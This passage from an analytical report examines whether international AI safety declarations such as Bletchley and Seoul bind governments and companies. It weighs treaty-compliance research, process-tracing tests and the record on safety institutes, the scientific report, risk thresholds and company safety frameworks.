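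Campaigners for safety can try to reconcile the norms of safety and innovation by arguing that people will not use technology they do not trust. The Seoul leaders took this approach when they treated safety and innovation as related goals. This makes a safety norm easier to accept, but it also lets a government concentrate on innovation and claim to be honouring the whole declaration.

### Whether more declarations make a stronger norm

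Governments and international bodies have produced many texts on AI. CIGI counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI alone and found little agreement among them beyond the view that existing international law applies. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that this abundance does harm. He compares it to printing money, since each declaration is worth less if governments issue more of them without becoming better able to enforce them.

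In Aesop's fable, the villagers stop listening because the shepherd boy lies about the wolf. Floridi thinks that the warnings about AI are true but that people learn to ignore them because nothing happens afterwards. Audiences tire of summits that all claim to be historic and begin to see the institutions behind them as putting on a show. Companies and governments face the same incentives as before, so they attend the meetings, sign the texts and change very little.

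He adds that the declarations may mislead people who don't follow the subject closely. These people see so much activity that they reasonably assume someone is in charge, which reduces the pressure for real regulation. Better-informed critics spend their limited time drafting principles, and when they demand binding rules, governments can point to the process already under way.

Floridi does not reject all nonbinding texts. He distinguishes iterative soft law, which leads towards binding rules, from substitutive soft law, which takes their place. To tell them apart, he asks whether a text

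- has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing it
- prepares for a binding agreement by a stated date
- gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors
- requires any monitoring or reporting.

He considers the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts substitutive. This judgment is slightly harsh on the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds, but the plan falls well short of each of his four tests.

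One reply is that norms usually begin with repetition. Campaigners for women's suffrage repeated their demands for decades before most governments listened, and surviving many challenges may strengthen a norm. Floridi accepts that a first declaration can set an agenda and a second can reinforce it. He also notes that decades of nonbinding principles on data protection shaped the EU's binding privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Nuclear governance also developed slowly. The first nuclear explosions took place in 1945, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

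Floridi answers that AI is changing too quickly for such a slow process and that the most powerful governments and companies benefit from keeping the rules fragmented. European data protection also had advantages that global AI governance lacks, including a powerful regulator and a clearly defined subject. But he sees more hope for narrow agreements on catastrophic risks, where even rivals have a common interest.

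Floridi says his argument would fail if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. There is little evidence either way. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, but its members had started work on it before the Bletchley summit, and it deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Floridi relies on research into how people respond to repeated warnings and on the failure of self-regulation by technology companies, and he does not measure whether governments pay less attention to each new AI declaration.

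The content of the declarations probably matters more than their number. A reluctant government can easily show goodwill by signing ten declarations that all promise cooperation, and then cite whichever suits it best. If each declaration instead adds a date or a specific duty, the government has fewer excuses left every time it signs. The landmine campaign succeeded by asking governments for a complete ban and giving them fourteen months to agree to it, rather than by getting them to repeat the modest limits they had already accepted at the UN.

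## Which observable signs would show that a declaration binds

A government that keeps a promise may only be doing what it already planned to do. A declaration binds a state only if the state acts differently because of it, and nobody can observe how the state would have acted otherwise. Treaty researchers have argued about this problem since the 1990s, and it is at least as serious for declarations with no legal force.

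### Easy promises and willing signatories

By the mid-1990s, a group of scholars had found that states generally kept their treaties and that punishment had little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that most of these treaties may have required little. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras, so she counts the mistakes at their concerts and at concerts in a rival district that made no cuts. She finds equally few in both, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise choose promises they are sure to keep.

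Downs and colleagues look at an agreement's depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Researchers can estimate what states would have done from their policies at signing or from the trend in earlier years. Deeper agreements make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger enforcement. In one model, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a cheat would face two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The AI declarations provide for no retaliation, so a good record of compliance might only mean that they are shallow.

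A pledge can also appear to change behaviour when only states already willing to comply made it, which is called a selection effect. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Her data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent, so signing seems to have had a large effect.

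However, the IMF usually urges countries to sign only after they have removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in the few years before signing. Once von Stein allowed for other measurable differences, countries that would sign within four years behaved much like those that had already signed. She concluded that the legal commitment itself had little effect.

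Her article challenged earlier research by Beth Simmons, who had estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can screen out unwilling states and still constrain those that join. A government may sign sincerely, be tempted to break its word in a crisis, and keep it because its reputation is at stake. It may also reform before signing because it intends to sign, in which case the treaty caused part of that early improvement.

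To test this, they paired countries that signed with countries that had not signed but had similar economies and records of restrictions. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, although the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1. Pairing cannot remove unmeasured differences, such as a government's determination to reform. In a review of research on treaty compliance, Simmons herself called the available methods "highly imperfect".

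Researchers could hardly use this approach for AI, since no country resembles the United States closely enough to show what it would have done without the Bletchley Declaration. The theory behind the reply also fits declarations less well than treaties. Simmons and Hopkins argue that treaties screen states partly because a government has to assemble political support for ratification. A summit text needs no ratification, so it screens out fewer reluctant governments, and those that sign put less of their reputation at stake.

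### Delivery, precision and domestic uptake

Without a good comparison group, the evidence has to come from what individual states do and how they explain it. Eight signs are useful: delivery, precision, domestic uptake, persistence, justification, cost, invocation and spread. They resemble a framework by Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, which Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026) summarise in *Norms*. In that framework, a norm's strength is measured by whether states accept it in treaties and debate, comply with it, build it into their institutions, and react when others violate it. But a norm can be strong for reasons unrelated to a particular declaration, so each sign has to be weighed against other possible causes.

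Delivery means governments do what they promised, on time. Publishing an agreed report or opening a promised testing institute would count, but holding another meeting about it would not. All four mechanisms could produce delivery, but audience costs should have the most effect on promises with deadlines, because critics can easily see when a government misses one. The main alternative explanation is that the government had already decided to act. Budgets and announcements from before the declaration can help show whether it had. Delivery is stronger evidence that the declaration binds when the government had earlier opposed the measure.

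It isn't always clear when the period before a declaration ends. Bennett's *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* advises evaluators to consider starting from the moment people learned that a programme was coming, because they may have changed their behaviour in anticipation. Britain announced its AI summit in June 2023, five months before governments met at Bletchley. A policy adopted that autumn could have been an early effect of the summit or part of the reason for holding it.

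Precision means that later texts become more specific, for instance by replacing "as appropriate" with a date or a numerical threshold. Rhetorical entrapment could produce this through small steps that are each awkward to refuse. Under cheap talk theory, governments whose interests have moved closer together can also communicate in finer detail. But texts may also become more precise because officials have learned more about the technology, or because the host invited only like-minded states. The best comparison is therefore between texts that the same governments signed.

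Domestic uptake means a declaration's content enters national law and budgets. A law that requires companies to test their models would count, especially if the government also paid for people to check the results. Internalisation, the last stage of the norm life cycle, should look like this. Domestic uptake can also raise audience costs, since a government that breaks its own law is easier to criticise.

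A domestic scandal or an accident could also produce a law that matches the declaration. The evidence that the declaration influenced the law is stronger if the relevant clause was missing from drafts written before the summit and appeared afterwards in words similar to the declaration's. A minister's speech citing the declaration is much weaker evidence, because ministers like to cite international agreements in support of what they already want.

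### Persistence and justification

Persistence means that a commitment survives a change of government. The new leaders did not make the promise and may dislike it, so it is hard to attribute their compliance to their predecessors' convictions. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) found that a shift in the executive towards either the left or the right affected compliance even with legal commitments on opening capital markets.

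An established norm should survive a change of government because officials treat it as normal. Audience costs are less certain to protect a commitment, since voters may not blame a leader for breaking a predecessor's promise. A policy can also survive because both parties want it or because the new government has not yet got round to ending it. Its survival is better evidence that the declaration binds if the new government has reviewed the policy, had a real opportunity to end it, and kept it.

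One sign is how a government justifies departing from the declaration. If it says an emergency forced it to skip a safety test, it accepts that it should normally have run the test. If it says governments have no business demanding such tests, it rejects the norm. In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) found that norms are likely to weaken when challengers dispute their core claims, but remain robust when the dispute is only about how to apply them, as long as it does not become permanent. A government that claims a new exception every year should therefore cause concern, even if it keeps praising the norm.

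Excuses are consistent with both rhetorical entrapment and norm theory, but they are easy to make, and diplomats often avoid open confrontation for other reasons. An excuse is better evidence that officials take the norm seriously if it appears in a confidential memo or is offered to supporters who would have preferred defiance.

### Cost

One sign that a declaration binds a state is that the state complies even when doing so is against its interests. For example, it might delay a profitable AI model because the model failed a test the state had promised to run. Either audience costs or rhetorical entrapment could explain this, but cheap talk alone could not.

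A dispute over the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, is a useful model. After the Court's creation in 2002, the United States asked other countries to sign agreements never to surrender Americans to it. According to Human Rights Watch (2009), the United States withheld military aid from some 20 members of the Court that resisted, including Benin, Mali, Brazil and Peru. Cotton reported in the *African Human Rights Law Journal* that 54 governments had publicly refused to sign by May 2007, while 100 had reportedly signed.

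Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, found that American power and threats only partly explained how governments responded when the United States asked them not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. Many governments that refused stressed the Court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home emphasised the importance of keeping their commitment to it. She concluded that commitments "do not just screen states; they also constrain".

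The case is an imperfect comparison because the Court rests on a treaty rather than a declaration. The European Union was also urging governments to refuse, so some may have been choosing between two powerful partners. But the loss of aid was visible, and the governments knew about the threat in advance. Evidence on AI would need to show a similarly visible and foreseen loss, perhaps through company lobbying or a defence ministry's objections from before the decision. Otherwise a sceptic could argue that compliance must have served the state's interest because the state complied.

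### Invocation and spread

Invocation means that others cite the declaration against a government that has violated it, as Soviet dissidents did with the Helsinki Final Act. Friendly references in summit speeches do not count. Rhetorical entrapment depends on invocation, because critics cannot shame a government with a declaration that everyone has forgotten. But critics will cite almost anything that helps their case, so the government's response matters more than the number of citations. It is a good sign if the government feels obliged to answer, and a much better one if it changes course without being offered a separate deal.

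A declaration spreads when more states join it, including critical states. A norm cascade would produce this, but a government might also join to please the host or gain access to foreign technology. More states can join without much changing, as happened with the American pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests. One critical state changing its conduct is better evidence that a declaration binds than dozens of signatures from states with nothing to give up.

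### How strongly each sign should change an observer's mind

Political scientists use process tracing to judge rival explanations of a single case from detailed evidence about how events unfolded. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sets out four tests that Stephen Van Evera described in 1997. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

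A hoop test checks for evidence that must be present if a claim is true. Suppose someone claims that a declaration led a government to fund a testing institute. If the government approved the money before anyone had proposed the summit, the claim fails. If the approval came later, the claim could still be true, but so could other explanations. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false, such as cabinet minutes showing that ministers opposed the institute and funded it only because they had signed the declaration. Not finding such minutes only slightly weakens the claim, since few cabinets release them.

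Straw-in-the-wind evidence, such as a minister's praise for the declaration, can slightly support an explanation but can't confirm or eliminate it. A doubly decisive test would confirm one explanation and eliminate the others, but evidence that strong is rare. Mahoney points out that hoop and smoking-gun tests also become straw-in-the-wind tests when the evidence is seriously in doubt.

Bennett treats these categories as points on a continuous scale. What matters is how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under its rivals. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a declaration binds a particular state. This starting estimate is the prior. The observer then sees a sign that has a probability of 0.8 if the declaration binds and 0.4 if it does not. Under Bayes' theorem, the new probability is

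(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 1/3

The sign is twice as likely if the declaration binds, yet the observer should still think that it probably does not. A rarer sign can have a much larger effect:

| Type of sign | Probability if the declaration binds | Probability if it does not | New estimate if the sign appears | New estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
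| Rare | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Misleading | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The rare sign is eight times as likely to appear if the declaration binds as if it doesn't, so seeing it raises the estimate to two thirds. The misleading sign might be another declaration repeating the same vague promises. Governments that take the promises seriously might well issue one, but governments that want to avoid firmer rules would be even more likely to do so, so seeing one lowers the estimate.

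Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Three independent signs, each twice as likely to appear if the declaration binds as if it doesn't, would raise the estimated probability that it binds from 0.2 to two thirds. But the signs often share a cause. If one determined minister opened the institute, wrote the law and negotiated a more precise text, counting these as three independent signs would overstate the evidence.

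These probabilities are all invented for illustration. Bennett notes that social scientists usually lack the data to estimate them well, and suggests trying different priors to see how much the conclusion changes. Someone who started with a prior of 0.05 would reach only about 0.1 after the common sign and 0.3 after the rare one. Writing the numbers down at least lets two people see whether they disagree about the evidence or about their priors.

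### Why silence is hard to interpret

If nobody reports that a state has broken its promise, the state may have kept it, hidden the breach or escaped scrutiny. A briefing by TASO, a British organisation that evaluates higher education programmes, borrows an example of when finding nothing is good evidence. Someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none can reasonably conclude that there is none, because the search would almost certainly have found any. A lack of reported breaches is weaker evidence, because outsiders can seldom search an AI laboratory so thoroughly.

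The absence of reported breaches is much stronger evidence of compliance when breaches are likely to be detected. Suppose an observer initially thinks a state is equally likely to have kept or broken a promise. If a breach would come to light 80 percent of the time, hearing of no breach raises the probability of compliance from 50 to 83 percent. If it would come to light only 10 percent of the time, the probability rises to 53 percent.

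Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, advise researchers to ask whether the people involved had reasons to leave traces. Governments have reasons to hide breaches. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards, which was easier to conceal because the convention had no inspections.

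Restraint can be just as hard to see. A company that delays a dangerous model may keep quiet so that competitors don't learn what it can do, and a government that cancels a secret military project may never admit it existed. A declaration could therefore have important effects that leave no public trace. Because a declaration with no effect would also leave no trace, the lack of one can't show whether the declaration worked.

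Opponents' silence during negotiations can be a sign of rhetorical entrapment, but they may also stop objecting because the text has become too weak to worry about. If the text had come to require more by the time the objections stopped, entrapment is the better explanation.

### Ranking the signs

The signs below are ranked by how much each should count when it appears, strongest first. The ranking is a judgement, and a well-documented example of a low-ranking sign could outweigh a doubtful example of a higher one.

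| Sign | If it appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost | Strong support if the state clearly expected to lose by complying | Little evidence, unless the state faced such a choice and broke its word |
| 2. Persistence | Fairly strong support if the new government disliked the policy | Strong evidence against lasting effects in that state |
| 3. Invocation | Fairly strong support if the target changes course, otherwise weak | Strong evidence against entrapment if critics ignored a clear breach |
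| 4. Domestic uptake | Moderate support if the declaration changed a draft law or budget | Moderate evidence against after several years |
| 5. Justification | Moderate support, because excuses are cheap | Strong evidence against if the state openly rejects the norm |
| 6. Spread | Weak support unless a critical state joins and changes its conduct | Strong evidence against a cascade if critical states keep refusing |
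| 7. Precision | Weak support | Moderate evidence against if several successive texts stay vague |
| 8. Delivery | Weak support, because governments choose promises they can keep | Strong evidence against if the promise was clear and within the state's power |

Delivery ranks last among the signs, although journalists and campaigners can check it most easily. It is mainly a hoop test, because a state that failed to keep a clear promise it could easily have kept was probably not bound by it, but a state that kept its promise may have planned to act that way anyway. Sacrifice is more like a smoking gun, since few other explanations remain once a state has knowingly given up something valuable.

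The signs near the top are also harder to fake. Bennett warns that people may manipulate indicators once they know evaluators will use them. A government that expects outsiders to count AI safety institutes can open a token one, but faking the loss of a profitable product or a military advantage would be much harder.

### What would count against each mechanism

A declaration could fail through one mechanism and still work through another, so each mechanism needs its own test. Cheap talk is supposed to change what a rival expects. A joint statement failed as cheap talk if two governments would both gain from mutual restraint but neither changed its plans or its estimates of the other afterward. Much of this evidence would be secret, although military budgets and later testimony might reveal some of it.

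Testing for audience costs requires comparing a leader who breaks a clear promise, and whose opponents publicise the breach, with a leader who adopts the same policy without having made a promise. If the first leader loses no more support than the second, that would count against the theory. A lack of punishment for ignoring a vague phrase would be much weaker evidence.

The strongest evidence against rhetorical entrapment would be a case where close allies quoted a government's own words back to it, and the government had no convincing reply but openly carried on without losing influence among them. If it gave way only after receiving money or a concession, bargaining would be the better explanation.

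A norm cascade should speed up without the same pressure on each new state. The cascade would look doubtful if adoption stopped among states that had little to lose, or if later states joined only in return for aid. The worst result would be a critical state rejecting the norm and other governments treating its decision as normal.

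## Whether governments and companies delivered what they promised at Bletchley and Seoul

At the Bletchley and Seoul summits, governments and companies made four promises specific enough for an outsider to check. Governments would build and connect AI safety institutes, support a joint scientific report, and work on thresholds for severe risk. Companies would publish safety frameworks. The institutes and the report now exist, but the shared thresholds do not. Twelve of the twenty companies had published frameworks as of the latest full count, in December 2025.

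### The safety institutes and their network

By the Paris summit in February 2025, eight of the eleven participants in the Seoul Declaration had a safety institute or an equivalent body.

| Government | Began | Resources and role |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Initial £100 million; tests advanced models |
| United States | November 2023 | Up to $10 million for 2024; tests models and writes guidance |
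| Japan | February 2024 | Writes testing guidance |
| European Union | 2024 | AI Office, which supervises the EU's rules for general-purpose models |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Builds on an existing university research centre |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state-funded research institute |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years, mainly for research |
| France | January 2025 | Coordinates existing public bodies |

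Only the EU's office has legal authority over developers. The others depend on companies to let them test a model before its release. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to allow such tests, but three had not given the British institute access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Cooperation later improved, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised the institute for starting large-scale tests as soon as it received a model.

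The institutes can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested one, Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it did not achieve the most severe kind of software attack on any of 41 tasks. The most capable proprietary models averaged 20 such attacks with their safeguards off.

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after leaders at the Seoul summit declared their ambition to build one. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

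The summits only partly explain why the institutes exist. Ritchie and colleagues trace the British institute to a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for in spring 2023, before it announced the summit. The money was originally meant to help Britain develop and adopt AI models. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May, and in June he announced the summit and shifted the taskforce's focus to safety. His growing concern about AI probably explains both decisions.

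The Bletchley Declaration also cannot have caused President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed two days earlier, on 30 October 2023. The order required developers of the most advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Preparations for the summit may have affected the order's timing, but American officials had been negotiating voluntary safety pledges with AI companies since before July.

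The summits more plausibly influenced the later institutes. Canada announced funding for its institute in April 2024, five months after Bletchley, and South Korea opened its own six months after hosting the second summit. But these governments may have copied Britain because its institute looked useful rather than because they felt bound by anything they had signed.

### The International AI Safety Report

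At Bletchley, governments also agreed to support a regular report on the science of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and an interim version appeared in May 2024. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers looked forward to seeing the final version before the French summit. The British institute published it on time, in January 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) counts contributions from 33 countries.

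Bengio's team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025 and a second full report in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the second report.

Governments kept their promise to support a joint scientific report on AI safety more clearly than any other, and so many of them probably would not have worked on a single report in 2024 without the summits. But this promise was easy to keep, because the report makes no policy recommendations and a government can support it without agreeing to act on its findings.

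It could still help governments agree on how dangerous AI is, which matters if they are to trust one another's promises of restraint. The first report included the possibility that humans could lose control of AI, with consequences as severe as "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". But it also recorded deep disagreement among experts about how likely this was, so governments that favor restraint and those reluctant to accept it can both cite the report.

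### The missing thresholds for severe risk

The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready before the Paris summit, but they arrived without any. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had held a public consultation on thresholds in 2024, and the new network of institutes had issued a joint statement on risk assessment that November. The statement set out principles, such as making assessments transparent and reproducible, but did not define the level of risk that governments would treat as severe. The Paris declaration did not set thresholds either, and no later summit had produced shared ones by the end of 2026.

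Some governments have set numerical thresholds of their own, but for other purposes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and Biden's order used 10<sup>26</sup> for its reporting rules. These figures help regulators decide which models to examine, but they don't show whether a model is dangerous, and they become less useful as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

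The ministers wanted thresholds based on what a model can do, and so far companies have mostly written their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reproduces many of them. In the policies METR compared in December 2025, OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk depended on how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Because the companies set separate thresholds, a new model could cross OpenAI's but not Meta's if a rival's model already offered the same dangerous help.

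The failure may be partly technical. Scholefield and colleagues describe testing AI models as an immature science, in which small changes to the wording of a question can alter the result. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. But companies drafted thresholds despite this uncertainty, and governments could have published provisional ones. The ministers also did not assign any institute or ministry to draft them, and the French hosts were more interested in economic growth.

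The lack of progress also weakens the case that the declarations are precise. The governments described severe risks more exactly at Seoul than at Bletchley, but then got no closer to the thresholds that would have made those descriptions usable.

### The companies' safety frameworks

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. Their main promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

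Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined only days before the Paris deadline, as MLex (2025) reported. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR tracks what all twenty companies have published:

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published a first framework after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
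| Published only a related document | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The Seoul commitments cannot explain the three earliest frameworks, and Magic published its own before it signed. But Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in the ten days up to the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. Some might have published one eventually, but all five are very unlikely to have done so in those ten days without the deadline.

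After that, the number of frameworks stopped growing. METR had already counted twelve in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and there were still twelve in December.

### What the frameworks commit companies to do

Many of the frameworks leave out things the companies had promised. According to METR's comparison, nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six contain all three: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On this measure, fewer than a third of the signatories had published what they agreed to at Seoul.

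Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged the same twelve documents more strictly, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

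The weakest areas included plans for discovering unfamiliar risks and for preventing a loss of control over AI. Most of the companies also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as whether to pause development. Governments had kept the same freedom at Bletchley. However, the scores measure written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

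Companies have since weakened some of their strongest commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it turned some of its binding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

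The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why, so a revision is not automatically a breach. But the promise not to develop or deploy an unacceptably dangerous model had no exception for competition. A company that will pause only if its rivals do is again waiting for others to move first, which is the problem the commitments were supposed to reduce.

The institute's panel may have been inclined to judge companies harshly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several members are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. Mistral, which received the lowest score, objected that the index penalised companies that release open-weight models. That may be fair for some of the grades, but it does not explain why Mistral had still not published the framework it promised in 2024.

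### The three Chinese signatories

None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a framework by December 2025, though sources disagree about Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the Future of Life Institute listed Zhipu as having published one. METR did not, and the institute reported in July 2026 that the company had not published one.

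Z.ai has sometimes acted cautiously even though it has not published the document it promised at Seoul. In August 2026 it delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the risk that people would use it for cyberattacks. An open-weight developer that delays a release risks losing customers to a competitor. There is no evidence that the Seoul commitments caused the delay.

Seventeen Chinese companies also signed domestic AI safety commitments in December 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the language closely resembled the Seoul text. Seoul may have influenced these pledges, but they are a poor substitute for published frameworks that foreigners can check.

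### How companies kept their White House pledges

As with the Seoul commitments, companies kept some of their promises to the American government and neglected others. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined pledges that sixteen companies had made, beginning in July 2023. It divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had arranged for outsiders to test its models. A company received a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

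The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had joined only in July 2024. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average score in that category was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The company may have protected its weights well but kept the details secret, and a company that develops few models of its own has less to protect. A high score is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI may have done much of the same work without a pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that each company report what it has changed since signing, which would help outsiders judge whether the pledge affected companies' behavior.

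Both sets of pledges produced more documents than proof of safer conduct. A clear advantage of the Seoul commitments was that anyone could check on a particular day whether a company had published its framework.

### From voluntary frameworks to law

Governments have now made parts of the companies' promises compulsory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main rules. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models must write a safety framework with measurable levels of risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way.

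California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. These laws give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

Legislators probably did not take these ideas directly from the declarations. Later summit texts often refer explicitly to Bletchley and Seoul. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), for example, presents itself as following on from Bletchley. The laws, however, mostly just resemble the summit texts. The AI Act instructed the drafters of the EU code to take account of "international approaches", which could include Seoul but also covers much else.

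The dates also weaken the case for a direct effect. The European Parliament added rules for general-purpose AI to its version of the AI Act in June 2023, five months before Bletchley. In California, a senator introduced the predecessor to Senate Bill 53 in February 2024, three months before Seoul. That bill, which the governor vetoed, required written safety protocols. Anthropic had published the first company framework in September 2023, so legislators in both places could have borrowed the idea from industry.

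An indirect effect is more plausible. Only three of the twenty signatories had safety frameworks before Seoul, but twelve had them by the time California's legislators passed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The legislators described these frameworks as an industry best practice that major developers had already adopted voluntarily, and companies could no longer easily argue that requiring them was impractical.

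South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks and to monitor safety incidents. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, which suggests a connection, but a parliamentary subcommittee had approved an earlier AI bill in February 2023, before either summit. The law's use of computing power to decide which models need extra scrutiny is also closer to the EU's approach than to anything in the Seoul texts. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

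Britain has been slower to legislate, despite hosting the first summit. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 election manifesto, but the government had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

In 2026 the EU's legislators also agreed to postpone the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay mainly affected parts of the Act other than the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules had applied since August 2025, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

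The declarations have a mixed record of being taken up in domestic law. Much of what companies promised at Seoul is now law in important jurisdictions, but no legislature is known to have added a clause because its government had signed a summit declaration.

### Were the summits only pageantry?

In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) anticipated much of Floridi's criticism when she complained of "AI summit pageantry". She also feared that companies would pick whichever voluntary guidelines suited them.

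She was writing in October 2024, before the scientific report and most of the company frameworks appeared. The results are more than symbolic because governments now have a common source of evidence about AI risks, several have institutes that can test models, and outsiders can compare what companies have promised. The rush to publish before Paris is particularly strong evidence that the summits had some effect.

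Her criticism is stronger for decisions that would require governments or companies to give something up. Nobody has shown that a government restricted a valuable AI project, or that a company withheld a profitable model, because of Bletchley or Seoul. Companies were also free to choose which guidelines to follow, as she had warned. Eight signatories missed the deadline for publishing a framework and faced no formal penalty.

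The summits worked best when they set a deadline and made someone responsible for meeting it. Bengio's team had to finish a report, and each company had to publish its own framework. The thresholds also had a target date, but 27 countries and the EU shared responsibility for them, and no government had to explain why they never appeared.

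## The United States and the United Kingdom: from sponsors of the declarations to refusing one

Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in the United States in January 2025, both within fifteen months of the Bletchley summit. Neither new government signed the closing statement of the Paris summit, which ended on 11 February 2025. Their choices are the best available test of persistence and justification, because both governments had inherited the promises of 2023.

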